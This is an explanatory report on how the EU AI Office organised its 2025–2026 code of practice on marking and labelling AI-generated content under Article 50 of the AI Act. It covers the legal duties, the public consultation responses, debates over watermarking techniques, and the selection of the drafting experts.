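# How the EU AI Office launched its code of practice on AI-generated content, September to November 2025

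## What Article 50 requires and why a code was needed

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, and mainly requires transparency for a further group. Article 50 contains the transparency rules, which require organisations to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and to make AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text recognisable as such. In September 2025 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act at EU level, began organising a voluntary code of practice on the duties concerning content. Independent experts started drafting it in November 2025, and the final text, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code), appeared on 10 June 2026.

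Article 50 places duties on providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. A company can be both.

### The duties and their exceptions

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but within Article 50 it replaced only paragraph 7, on codes of practice. The duties are the same as at the launch, apart from a short transition period for marking by older systems. The table summarizes the duties from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act.

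| Paragraph | Who bears the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The AI nature is obvious; the law authorises the system for fighting crime (unless the public uses it to report offences) |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated | The system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially alter the input; authorised crime-fighting |
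| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that infer emotions, or sort people into categories, from biometric data | Tell the people exposed that the system is operating | The law permits the use for fighting crime |
| 50(4), deepfakes | Deployers who generate or manipulate deepfakes | Disclose that the content is AI-generated or manipulated | Authorised crime-fighting; lighter disclosure for evident art, satire and fiction |
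| 50(4), text | Deployers whose AI text informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the text is AI-generated or manipulated | Authorised crime-fighting; human review or editorial control, together with editorial responsibility |

Some of the exceptions are open to interpretation. A chatbot's provider may leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with a machine, a test borrowed from consumer law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the official interpretation of the article, allow this exception only where almost no doubt remains, as with a coding assistant open only to professional developers. The editing exception is broader. Spellchecking, translation, red-eye removal and turning a black-and-white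 picture into colour need no mark, but summarising a text does, as does removing a person from a photograph if that changes what the picture means.

Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people in a clear and distinguishable way, no later than their first interaction or exposure, and to meet any applicable accessibility rules. The European Commission reads "first" as first for each person, so every new viewer of a video has to be able to see the label. If people are likely to start watching halfway through, a notice in the opening seconds is not enough by itself. A line in the terms of use does not count. The rule is harder to apply to machine-readable marks, which people cannot see. For these, the Commission takes first exposure to be the moment when somebody decides to check a file and opens a detection tool.

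### A fake photograph of a politician

Suppose a company sells an image generator. A political campaign uses it to make a realistic photograph of a rival politician at a meeting that never took place, and posts the picture online.

As the provider, the company must ensure that from the day the generator goes on the EU market, its images carry a mark that software can read, such as an invisible watermark or metadata attached to the file. Article 50(2) also requires that people who come across the images have some way to check for the mark. These duties apply even if the company is based outside Europe, offers the product for free, or releases it under an open-source licence, which exempts many AI systems from the Act entirely. The subject of the picture doesn't matter at this stage, so even a picture of a teapot must be marked. If users talk to the generator as they would to a chatbot, Article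 50(1) may apply as well.

The campaign is the deployer because it decided to use the system and what to use it for. It must label the picture if it is a deepfake, meaning an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic photograph of a sitting politician clearly meets this definition. The European Commission does not require intent to deceive, and it may be enough that part of the foreseeable audience would mistake the picture for real. The campaign therefore has to add a notice that people can see without software, and cannot rely on the provider's watermark instead. The label satisfies only the transparency requirement, and the picture may still infringe the politician's rights or break other laws.

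If the campaign instead commissioned an advertising agency and had no say in whether or how the agency used AI, the agency is the deployer. If a private supporter makes the picture at home and posts it on social media, nobody has to label it, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The social network that carries the picture is not a deployer either. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to. The largest platforms do have separate duties under the Digital Services Act. Many fake political pictures could therefore circulate without a label and not breach Article 50. The provider's mark is the only safeguard Article 50 offers for those pictures, so it matters whether marks survive reposting.

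Satire does not change the provider's duty, but it lightens the campaign's. The campaign must still disclose that AI made or altered the image, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The satire must be evident, as in one of the European Commission's examples, an altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock the politician's decisions. An ambiguous picture needs the standard label, as does a deepfake that both informs and entertains. A campaign would be unwise to rely on this exception for anything that voters might take as news. A picture of the politician flying unaided over parliament is probably not a deepfake, because it defies physics and misleads nobody, so the provider must mark it but the campaign need not label it.

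The case is harder when a campaign invents a convincing "ordinary voter" to praise its candidate. The Act refers to *existing* persons, but the Commission interprets this to include people who could plausibly exist, so the invented voter would also need a label. This interpretation fits the rule's purpose better than its wording, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle whether it is correct.

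For an AI-written news article about the same politician, the company behind the text generator must mark its output, just as the image company must. The newspaper, as deployer, would normally have to disclose that AI wrote the article, but not if an editor has reviewed it and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the editor to engage with the substance and at least check the facts, so a grammar check is not enough. If someone uses AI to rework the substance after the editor has signed off, the newspaper loses the exception.

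Pictures have no such exception. The editor may approve a deepfake to run beside the article, and the newspaper must still label it.

### Two instruments: the Code and the Guidelines

Article 50(2) requires the image company's technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. It does not name a technique, so the company has to work out how much cropping and compression a watermark should survive, and whether one company's detector should recognise another company's marks. Article 50(4) does not specify where on the picture the campaign's label goes or what it looks like. The fine for getting these things wrong can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

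The Act provides for two documents to fill the gap. Article 50(7) is the basis for the Code, and Article 96(1)(d) tells the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 50 (the Guidelines). The European Commission explained the difference in *Guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems*, a set of questions and answers that accompanied the launch in September 2025. The Guidelines would address the law's scope, definitions and exceptions, and would cover the whole of Article 50. The Code would offer practical measures, worked out with industry, researchers and civil society, for paragraphs 2 and 4 only, because Article 50(7) concerns the detection, marking and labelling of content. Any guidance on how companies should tell people they are talking to a chatbot would therefore be in the Guidelines.

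The finished documents followed this plan. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out commitments for providers on marking and detection in Section 1, and for deployers on labelling, with an optional EU icon, in Section 2. The Guidelines came later. The Commission published a draft in May 2026 (*Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act*, 2026) and the final text on 20 July. This order was awkward because the experts finished their measures for labelling deepfakes almost six weeks before the Commission finalised its guidance on what counts as a deepfake.

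The Guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects them to be the main reference document for the national authorities that enforce Article 50. Formal adoption of the Guidelines had to wait for translations, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 language versions.

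### What a signature changes

The Code is voluntary, but Article 50 binds providers and deployers whether or not they adhere to the Code, as the law firm MLGTS points out. Declining to sign is not a breach, and signing is one of several ways to show compliance.

Even that depends on the adequacy assessment, an official review of whether following the Code is enough to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that signatures were conditional on a positive result. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* dates the Commission's opinion to 8 July 2026 and the assessment by the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, to 9 July.

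Signing the Code simplifies supervision. In 2025 the European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it repeated this in the Guidelines. Authorities may also treat implemented commitments as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. Organisations that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, ideally by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one, and can expect more requests for information. The Code is voluntary, but these terms create a fairly strong incentive to sign. The European Commission requires signatories to accept every commitment in a section they sign. The image company in the example would sign Section 1 and the campaign Section 2.

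Still, signing the Code offers only limited protection. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council described codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect" and noted that they do not grant a presumption of conformity. Harmonised European standards do grant one. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise. Signatories to the Code have no such presumption, so an authority could in principle find that a company kept its commitments but still broke the law. Given what the Commission says it will examine, that seems unlikely to happen often.

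The same amendment removed the Commission's power under the original Article 50(7) to approve a code by implementing act, a binding legal measure that would give the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now makes a single assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, so the Code had already gone through the older procedure with its two assessments. The Commission regards the legal effects as the same.

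The one power the amendment left in place lets the Commission impose common rules on everyone by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate. Companies that didn't want the Commission to specify their watermarks therefore had a reason to want the voluntary process to work.

### How the Code differs from the GPAI Code

The AI Office had already organised another code of practice in 2024 and 2025, for providers of general-purpose AI models (the GPAI Code), which can each support many different products. The two codes have similar names and both deal at least partly with transparency, but they cover different subjects. The GPAI Code supports Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which require model providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data and, for the models with the greatest potential impact, manage systemic risks. Most of that information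 goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The Code on AI-generated content covers the output of finished systems and is meant to benefit the people who see or hear it. In the example, the GPAI Code might apply to the records kept about the model inside the image generator, but it would not help a voter looking at the photograph.

A developer can build marking into a model, so the European Commission lets model providers sign Section 1, although Article 50(2) binds only the providers of systems. This should help small companies that build an image app on somebody else's model. They may rely on the model's marks, but they must still show that those marks meet the requirements of Article 50(2).

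## The consultation of September and October 2025

The AI Office used a single online consultation to gather material for both the Code and the Guidelines. It opened the questionnaire on 4 September 2025 and later moved the deadline from 2 to 9 October, according to the European Commission's launch notice, *Commission launches consultation to develop guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems* (2025). A parallel call for people to help draft the Code closed on the same day.

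The Commission invited companies, public bodies, researchers, civil society organisations, supervisory authorities and citizens to respond. The questionnaire was only in English and respondents had to classify AI systems under Article 50, so it probably attracted few citizens without a professional interest. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, published its completed form, *Stakeholder consultation on transparency requirements for certain AI systems under Article 50 AI Act* (2025), with the official instructions. Respondents could skip any section and keep their names private. The AI Office promised a summary of the results, using aggregated data and no direct quotations.

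The AI Office does not appear to have published a summary of the consultation responses. The nearest substitute is a few lines in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), by the independent experts who wrote the Code. They counted 187 written submissions but gave no breakdown by type of respondent or by answer.

Some respondents published their responses. The German Bar Association, AFME (which represents banks and other firms in wholesale finance) and the legal scholars Kwarkye, Kennedy and colleagues at the University of Galway all used the questionnaire's title for theirs. BSA (2025), a software industry association, summarised its submission, as did the human rights organisation WITNESS in *Navigating Human Rights in the EU AI Act*. An unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key recommendations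 for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*, covers much of the same ground, although it is not labelled as a response. This small, self-selected group gives a good idea of the arguments on each side, but not of how many respondents held each view.

### The questionnaire

The AI Office arranged its 24 questions in five sections.

| Section | Questions | What the AI Office asked for |
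|---|---|---|
| 1. Interactive AI, Article 50(1) | 1–4 | Systems that interact directly with people, and whether this is obvious (1); systems for fighting crime (2); ways to notify users (3); points to clarify (4) |
| 2. Marking, Article 50(2) | 5–9 | Systems that generate synthetic content, including doubtful cases (5); marking and detection techniques (6); grades for each technique (7); technical standards (8); points to clarify (9) |
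| 3. Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | 10–12 | Examples of systems (10); ways to inform the people exposed (11); points to clarify (12) |
| 4. Deepfakes and public-interest text, Article 50(4) | 13–20 | Systems that make deepfakes (13); doubtful cases (14); deepfakes for fighting crime (15); ways to label deepfakes (16); systems that write public-interest text (17); doubtful cases (18); ways to label text (19); points to clarify (20) |
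| 5. Horizontal questions | 21–24 | Timing and accessibility of notices (21); overlaps with the rest of the AI Act (22) and with other laws (23); recommendations for the Code (24) |

Section 2 was the most technical. For each marking technique, respondents gave its type, the kind of content it suits and its maturity, from early research to wide market adoption. They then rated it from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) on the four qualities that Article 50(2) requires, such as robustness, and on how accessible it is to the public.

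Section 3 was relevant only to the Guidelines. Respondents found even the basic duty unclear. The German Bar Association asked whether informing people of "the operation of the system" means disclosing that it is running or explaining how it works. Kwarkye and colleagues asked whether a chatbot that infers a user's mood from typed messages counts as an emotion recognition system at all, since text may not be biometric data.

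### How the format shaped the answers

Thirteen of the questions came with a table to fill in. Respondents typically named a system or technique, chose a verdict from a drop-down menu and justified it in a box of 500 characters, or about 75 words. Questions 14 and 18, on doubtful cases, allowed 400 characters. Question 24, the only one to ask directly for recommendations for the Code, allowed 750.

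This made sense for the Guidelines, which needed examples, and it must have made the submissions easier to compare. Some respondents supplied examples, including the Integrity Institute, which hoped in *Response to European Commission's Consultation on Transparency Requirements for Certain AI Systems* (2025) that the Commission would find its "use cases informative".

The tables worked badly where the answer depends on how people use a system. Question 13 asked whether a given system's deepfakes could form part of an evidently artistic or satirical work. The German Bar Association listed seven systems, including face-swapping tools and an app that animates old photographs, and chose "depends on the circumstances and context" for all seven. Any other answer would have been hard to justify, because the same face-swapping tool can produce a parody or a fraud.

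Legal argument was also difficult to fit into the form. Homo Digitalis left every table in Section 4 empty. Its two objections to the wording of the deepfake and text rules did not fit in the box for question 20, so it put roughly 400 words into a field meant for extra examples under question 19 and referred the reader there. AFME answered only three questions, all of which invited further points, and wrote in note form: "leverage existing processes; GDPR consistency is key" (the GDPR is the EU's data protection law). The form had no natural place for WITNESS's worry that governments could use disclosure tools to identify or censor journalists, which has little to do with any particular AI system.

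### When is it obvious that one is dealing with AI?

Homo Digitalis applied the exception for obvious AI to six systems in use in Greece. It mostly found the interaction obvious because the chatbot already identified itself as AI. The Greek government's chatbot, for example, has "AI" in its name and tells users that they are not communicating with a human. But a provider that gives such a notice already complies with the duty and doesn't need the exception. Alpha Bank's automated telephone line is a better test because it gives no notice. Homo Digitalis considered this obvious too, because callers know that businesses use automated systems to transfer them to a person. The final Guidelines read the exception strictly, so a bank relying on this argument would be taking a risk.

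The German Bar Association thought that a name such as "[company name] bot" often makes it obvious that users are dealing with an AI, unless children are among the intended users. It did not consider the greeting "Hello, I am Siri" sufficient, even though many people know that Siri is Apple's AI assistant. Kwarkye and colleagues, however, cited Siri as an example of good notification because it describes itself as a virtual assistant when asked. The German Bar Association has the better argument, because a user who has to ask gets the information too late to satisfy Article 50(5).

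Kwarkye and colleagues also questioned the legal test, saying it was unclear whether a cautious elderly person who is unfamiliar with AI counts as "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Both groups of lawyers wanted the Commission to list typical situations. AFME asked how a company should decide that something is obvious and how it should record the decision.

Industry mainly wanted to keep notices few and simple. AFME warned of a "cookie banner" effect, and BSA asked the Commission to confirm that a simple disclosure at the start of an interaction is enough. Homo Digitalis shared the worry about information overload but still wanted a label that stays visible, especially in conversations that are long, emotional or with children. It also wanted a notice when a human takes over from the machine.

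Respondents also found the word "interaction" unclear. The German Bar Association described an employee who sends a customer a message partly written by AI. Kwarkye and colleagues asked about recommendation systems on platforms such as TikTok, where users never give the system instructions but every click changes what they see next. AFME asked whether the word covers output that reaches people who never requested it.

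### What counts as synthetic text?

BSA asked for a definition of "synthetic text". A great deal of office software depends on where such text begins and exempt editing ends.

*Key recommendations* proposed excluding software code and very short text, especially text under 30 words. It argued that code instructs a computer and does not convey meaning to people, so unmarked code does not damage public trust in information. Marks become unreliable in very short text, which is a fair technical point, because a text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and a short text contains few choices. But the paper presented the length limit as a way to separate minor changes from major ones, and length is a poor guide to that, since a fabricated quotation can easily be shorter than 30 words.

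The lawyers and academics concentrated on writing assistants. The German Bar Association thought that grammar and spelling corrections were exempt and that substantial rewriting probably was not, then asked about the many cases in between, such as a system that suggests alternative phrasings. Kwarkye and colleagues found the status of Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, similarly unclear because its premium version restructures sentences and adjusts tone. For images, they suggested borrowing from copyright law and asking whether a filter produces something original. That seems the wrong test for a rule about deception, because deleting one person from a photograph takes no originality but can reverse the photograph's meaning.

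AFME wanted clarity on AI-generated drafts, including those a bank sends to clients, and on text that a human has reviewed. Human review can lift the deployer's duty to label, but not the provider's duty to mark.

*Key recommendations* also pointed out that some people with disabilities can speak only through a synthetic voice. The words are their own, but a standard AI mark could lead listeners or automatic filters to treat their speech as a machine's. The paper asked for a general exemption for accessibility features of this kind.

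### Matters of public interest

Homo Digitalis wanted a broad reading of "matters of public interest", the phrase on which the duty to label AI text depends. It argued that if the phrase covered only elections and government business, manipulative text about public health, the environment or corporate wrongdoing would not have to be labelled. It asked the Commission to follow the European courts' case law on public debate and to apply the duty wherever text is likely to influence public opinion or civic decisions among a reasonably broad audience.

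Homo Digitalis's test does not quite match the Act, although its focus on harm is attractive. The test depends on a publication's likely effect, whereas Article 50(4) depends on its purpose. A satirical story or an advertisement may influence opinion even if nobody published it to inform the public.

The German Bar Association showed how hard the existing words are to apply, but did not propose a test. It asked whether a magazine feature about a politician's home life is a matter of public interest, and whether a football match is one, depending on whether amateurs or national teams are playing. It also found it unclear whether "published" covers text behind a paywall, or text from a public agency's chatbot that explains subsidies to one citizen at a time. It was firmer on the editorial exception, saying that checking spelling and grammar is not enough, a position the Commission later took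 in the Guidelines.

*Key recommendations* focused more on who has to decide whether a text needs a label. A company that builds a text generator cannot know during development whether a customer will use it for a news article or a birthday speech, so the paper recommended that the deployer make the decision and bear the duty to label. This follows the Act, and it also means that the companies that build the systems do not have to make the most uncertain judgement in Article 50.

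### Deepfakes of things that do not exist

Homo Digitalis saw a loophole in the word "existing" in the Act's definition of a deepfake. A video of an invented official announcing a policy, or a news photograph of a disaster that never happened, may deceive people just as effectively even if it resembles nothing that exists. The organisation asked the Commission to "clarify or amend" the definition to cover any realistic content that a reasonably attentive audience would probably take for authentic.

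Only the EU legislature can amend the Act, so the Commission could at most clarify it. The German Bar Association's answers show why this would not be straightforward. It chose "not sure" for This Person Does Not Exist, a website that generates faces of imaginary people, noting that such faces are less likely to qualify on a strict reading and that people often use them as design material with no intention to deceive. Under Homo Digitalis's wording, an invented face in a company brochure could need a label. The association also pointed out that the Act does not specify who has to find the content convincing, and suggested the well-informed, observant person of Article 50(1).

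WITNESS had a different objection to the definition. It argued that much content now mixes human and AI contributions, and people keep remixing and reusing it, so classifying it as either "made by AI" or "made by human" is inaccurate. Industry was more interested in narrowing the duty. *Key recommendations* asked the AI Office to exclude video games from Article 50(4), arguing that publishing a game differs from deploying an AI system and that repeated notices would spoil play.

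AFME mentioned deepfakes mainly as a tool for cyberattacks. Because fraudsters are unlikely to label their deepfakes, AFME asked for clarification of platforms' role in finding and removing them, though it accepted that this might fall outside Article 50.

### Which marking techniques to favour

*Key recommendations* stated the clearest preference, for C2PA, an open standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. According to the paper, C2PA was mature and interoperable for images, audio, video and documents, but no technique was ready for plain text. It called for providers to remain free to choose a method for each type of content. BSA likewise opposed "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules".

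WITNESS, which has taken part in C2PA since 2020, also wanted the EU's rules to be compatible with it, provided that records explain how AI contributed to the content and do not require personal data about whoever made it. WITNESS warned that distrusting authentic material simply because it carries no record could harm people who film abuses on ordinary phones.

The two groups of lawyers disagreed sharply about watermarks and metadata. The German Bar Association gave both 4 out of 5 for robustness, while Kwarkye and colleagues called both weak and easy to remove. Kwarkye and colleagues preferred cryptographic signatures, which they rated strong and moderate in cost. They also rated blockchain records strong but expensive, and noted that ordinary users typically cannot read them.

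Neither group reported tests of its own, so the grades are best read as informed impressions. Both groups also put visible and invisible watermarks in one category. A single grade for the two means little, because cropping removes a logo in the corner but may not remove a pattern spread across the whole image. The German grade for metadata is especially generous, because the same submission explains that a user can delete metadata in Windows File Explorer. The German lawyers concluded that combining techniques, such as a watermark with metadata, detects AI content more robustly than either alone.

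*Key recommendations* also identified a problem that no combination fully solves. If an image generator is open source, anyone can study how it adds its watermark, which makes the watermark easier to remove.

### What became of the requests

Combining techniques is the only request that the experts linked to the consultation. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that a multi-layered approach was the one most recommended in the public consultation and expert input. Their first draft of the Code asked providers to add an invisible watermark and, where the file format allows it, signed metadata. Where these were insufficient, providers would also keep fingerprints or logs of their output. This was more prescriptive than industry had wanted, although the draft limited the commitment to what is technically feasible and allowed alternatives that work at least as well.

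The experts postponed a decision on the two proposed exclusions for text, software code and very short texts, and listed both as open technical questions. They mentioned thresholds as a possible answer for short texts. But they described code as "a specific type of AI-generated text", which *Key recommendations* had disputed.

WITNESS got a mixed result from the first draft. The draft distinguished fully AI-generated from AI-assisted content. This was better than a choice between AI and human but still coarse, since "AI-assisted" covered everything from removing an object in a photograph to rewriting an article. Providers would also have to preserve existing marks and forbid users to remove them, an issue WITNESS had wanted addressed. But the draft also encouraged providers to record the origin of purely human work. If that became common, people might well start to distrust authentic material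 without a record, as WITNESS feared.

The final Code came closer to industry's position on labelling tools than the first draft did. *Key recommendations* had accepted that providers might offer such tools as an option at a customer's request. The first draft went much further, requiring a labelling function switched on by default. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the final Code only encourages providers to offer an optional one. The timing is consistent with industry influence, but others also commented on the drafts, and nothing in the published record explains the change.

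The experts left definitions to the Commission, so the dispute over "existing" persons moved to the Guidelines. The final text includes people who could plausibly exist, which gives Homo Digitalis much of what it wanted without changing the Act. Whether its submission made any difference is unknown, as the Commission said only that its draft Guidelines of May 2026 took account of "the input from previous consultations". In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), a group of industry associations told the Commission on 3 July 2026 that they still had "significant concerns" about that draft.

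## Who could join the drafting and on what terms

Joining the drafting gave an organisation more chances to influence the Code than answering the questionnaire alone, because the experts collected comments on both drafts through an online survey open only to participants and observers. Outsiders could still write in, but they had no assurance that anyone would have time to read their comments. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had tried to examine extra feedback from "other stakeholders" "within the tight timeline". Organisations that wanted to be sure of being heard had to respond to the call for expression of interest, which the AI Office opened on 4 September 2025.

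### Who could apply

The European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the groups the AI Office invited: providers of generative AI systems, providers of transparency techniques (such as watermarking tools), associations of deployers, civil society organisations, academic experts and "other relevant organisations".

On this wording, a provider could apply in its own name, while deployers were expected to come through an association. In the earlier example, the company that sold the image generator could have applied by itself, but the political campaign that used it would have needed an association to represent it, unless it counted as another relevant organisation. A practical reason for this is that deployers include newspapers, advertising agencies and marketing departments all over the EU. Still, only providers had a clear right to apply individually,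 even though the European Commission described both providers and deployers as the "main addressees" of the Code.

Applicants filled in an online form by 9 October, five weeks after the call opened. The AI Office then checked their eligibility using their submissions and publicly available information. It had promised to invite every eligible applicant, and only the Chairs and Vice-Chairs went through a competitive selection.

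The European AI Office's 2024 *Call for Expression of Interest* for the GPAI Code shows the eligibility tests most clearly. Organisations had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public register of lobbyists. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so. Civil society groups needed a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest in the subject and evidence that they represented the people affected. Academics and other independent experts needed only relevant expertise and could be based anywhere.

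The AI Office probably applied similar tests in 2025. It described the eligibility check in almost the same words, and the European Commission later explained that some international and European organisations had not met the criteria. The AI Office invited these organisations as observers because of their expertise. Observers could attend the same plenaries, working group meetings and workshops as participants, and comment on the drafts through the same survey.

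The Commission also appears to count very large online platforms among the eligible groups. Their inclusion is slightly surprising, because Article 50 does not require them to preserve marks, but it made sense, since so much depends on whether marks survive reposting.

### The rules for participants and Chairs

A few days after the launch, Werner (2025) summarised the terms in *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice*. Each organisation could submit one application, which covered all its representatives. Participants had to contribute substantively by reviewing drafts and giving feedback, and the AI Office offered no pay.

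Individuals could apply to lead a working group instead. Werner reports that Chairs and Vice-Chairs had to be independent experts or academics and should expect weekly commitments and some intensive periods. The AI Office could publish the CVs and declarations of interest of its appointees. Nobody could be both a participant and a Chair or Vice-Chair. This rule is sensible because the Chairs decided which comments to accept, and a Chair who was also a participant would have judged their own side's submissions.

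Most of these terms match the 2024 call, in which the European AI Office said that Chairs and Vice-Chairs would not be paid either. The limit of one application per organisation and the ban on holding both roles seem to be new.

Unpaid work is easier for a large technology company, which can assign the drafts to its existing policy team, than for a small charity, which has to take somebody off other work. It was also considerably easier for Chairs and Vice-Chairs with university posts. The University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* reports that a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student supported Pedreschi in the role.

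Participants commented in meetings and in writing, but the Chairs and Vice-Chairs wrote the Code and could reject any comment. The Commission therefore overstates the participants' role when it states on its website that eligible stakeholders "drafted" the Code.

### The six experts

The AI Office presented its six appointees on 5 November 2025, less than four weeks after applications closed. Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice* that the leaders of one group had a more technological background, while those of the other came from media studies and law.

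Kalina Bontcheva chaired Working Group 1, which covered marking and detection by providers. The Vice-Chairs were Christian Riess and Dino Pedreschi, a professor at the University of Pisa. The drafts give Pedreschi three different titles, including Vice-Chair of Working Group 2, but the final Code lists him as Vice-Chair of Working Group 1. *Building Trust by Design* (Rovilos, 2025), an account by a company that took part, lists the six leaders' fields as AI security, digital forensics, law and media integrity. The first two presumably refer to Working Group 1. Digital forensics includes examining a file to determine whether somebody has altered it, which is useful when a picture has lost its marks.

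Anja Bechmann, professor of media studies at Aarhus University, chaired Working Group 2, which covered labelling by deployers. According to Aarhus University's *AU professor leads development of new EU code to ensure transparency*, Bechmann had already served on a Commission expert group on disinformation. Bechmann also contributed to a Danish government report of February 2025, which found that Danes are no better than chance at recognising AI-generated images. The Vice-Chairs were Giovanni De Gregorio, who holds a chair in law and technology at the Católica law schools in Portugal, and Madalina Botan, an associate professor at SNSPA, a university in Bucharest, and coordinator of its Center for Media Studies.

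Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that the AI Office had selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, and had considered geographical and gender diversity. In the 2024 call, independence meant having no financial or other interest that could affect a person's impartiality, and applicants had to declare any interests related to the code. The AI Office favoured academics again in 2025, which kept companies from writing the rules that would apply to them. But academics are less likely to know what it costs to watermark millions of images a day, or how a newsroom handles a picture an hour before publication, so they depended on the participants for that knowledge.

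### How many took part?

The European Commission counts "over 187 participants", including member states and external observers as well as industry, academia, civil society and rightsholders' organisations. The universities of the Chairs and Vice-Chairs give slightly different numbers. Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *The Code of Practice for the Transparency of GenAI Content* (2026) gives more than 180 stakeholders, Aarhus University gives 200, and the University of Pisa gives more than 200, apparently without counting the representatives of the 27 member states.

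The figure of 187 participants is uncertain, because the experts give the same number for written submissions to the public consultation. The two groups surely overlapped, but anyone could answer the questionnaire without joining the drafting, and member states and observers could join without answering it. The two totals are unlikely to match exactly, so somebody may have reused the number of submissions as the number of participants. It is also unclear whether a "participant" is an organisation or a person, since one application could cover several people. The evidence supports only an estimate of roughly 200.

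In November 2025, the AI Office published a list of participants with the minutes of the first workshops. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) describes attendance by generative AI companies, makers of tools for marking and detection, trade associations, civil society groups, universities, research institutes and international bodies. Neither it nor the Commission's later summaries give a number for each group, so they show that participants were varied but not whether the groups were balanced.

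Some participants announced their involvement. Homo Digitalis, which had answered the consultation, attended the opening plenary and said it was eager to join the working groups. WITNESS sent recommendations to both groups. Credo AI, the company behind Rovilos's account, had also contributed to the GPAI Code. It sells help with AI governance, and it planned to argue for testable controls and checklists that let companies prove their compliance. Such measures may be justified, but they would also create work for firms like Credo AI, so a participant could have a commercial interest in the Code without being a provider or a deployer.

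### The role of the member states

National governments took part through the AI Board, without having to answer the call. The Board set up a sub-group on transparency when the process began. *Member States' nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (Sioli, 2025), a letter from the director of the AI Office, asked each government to nominate one technical-level representative and one substitute from its ministries, preferably with expertise in several areas of Article 50. The letter is dated 24 September but was signed electronically on 3 October, 12 days before the nomination deadline of 15 October. The sub-group's first meeting was due on 23 October, almost two weeks before the opening plenary.

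Member states sent comments on the first draft through the Board. The Chairs and Vice-Chairs presented the second draft to the Board in person on 20 March 2026 and answered questions, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports that the Board reviewed the final version at its next meeting.

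The Board therefore helped to shape a text whose adequacy it later had to assess. This made late objections less likely, which was useful because companies needed the Code before August 2026. The Board's approval in July was also less independent than it might seem, because governments had already had several opportunities to ask for changes.

Members of the European Parliament had a smaller role. On 4 February 2026, representatives of the drafting groups discussed their progress with the Parliament's working group that monitors how the AI Act is put into practice. Bontcheva and colleagues included the members' contributions in the second draft. Parliament had no part in the adequacy assessment.

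### Comparison with the GPAI Code

The AI Office reused much of the procedure from the GPAI Code, on a smaller scale. The European Commission's *The kick off Plenary for the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives the attendance and number of consultation responses for the earlier process, and the World Internet Conference (2025) gives the number of experts.

| | GPAI Code | Code on AI-generated content |
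|---|---|---|
| Working groups | 4 | 2 |
| Independent experts who wrote the text | 13 | 6 |
| Submissions to the consultation | Almost 430 | 187 |
| Reported participation | Nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening plenary | Over 187 participants in the whole process |
| Workshops | Some for model providers only | Open to all participants and observers |

The table's figure of nearly 1,000 for the GPAI Code counts people at one online meeting, and an organisation could send more than one, so it does not show that five times as many organisations worked on that Code. The consultation figures are easier to compare, and their ratio is a little over two to one. Both processes had about three experts per working group. Because the later Code had fewer participants, its experts probably had more time for each comment.

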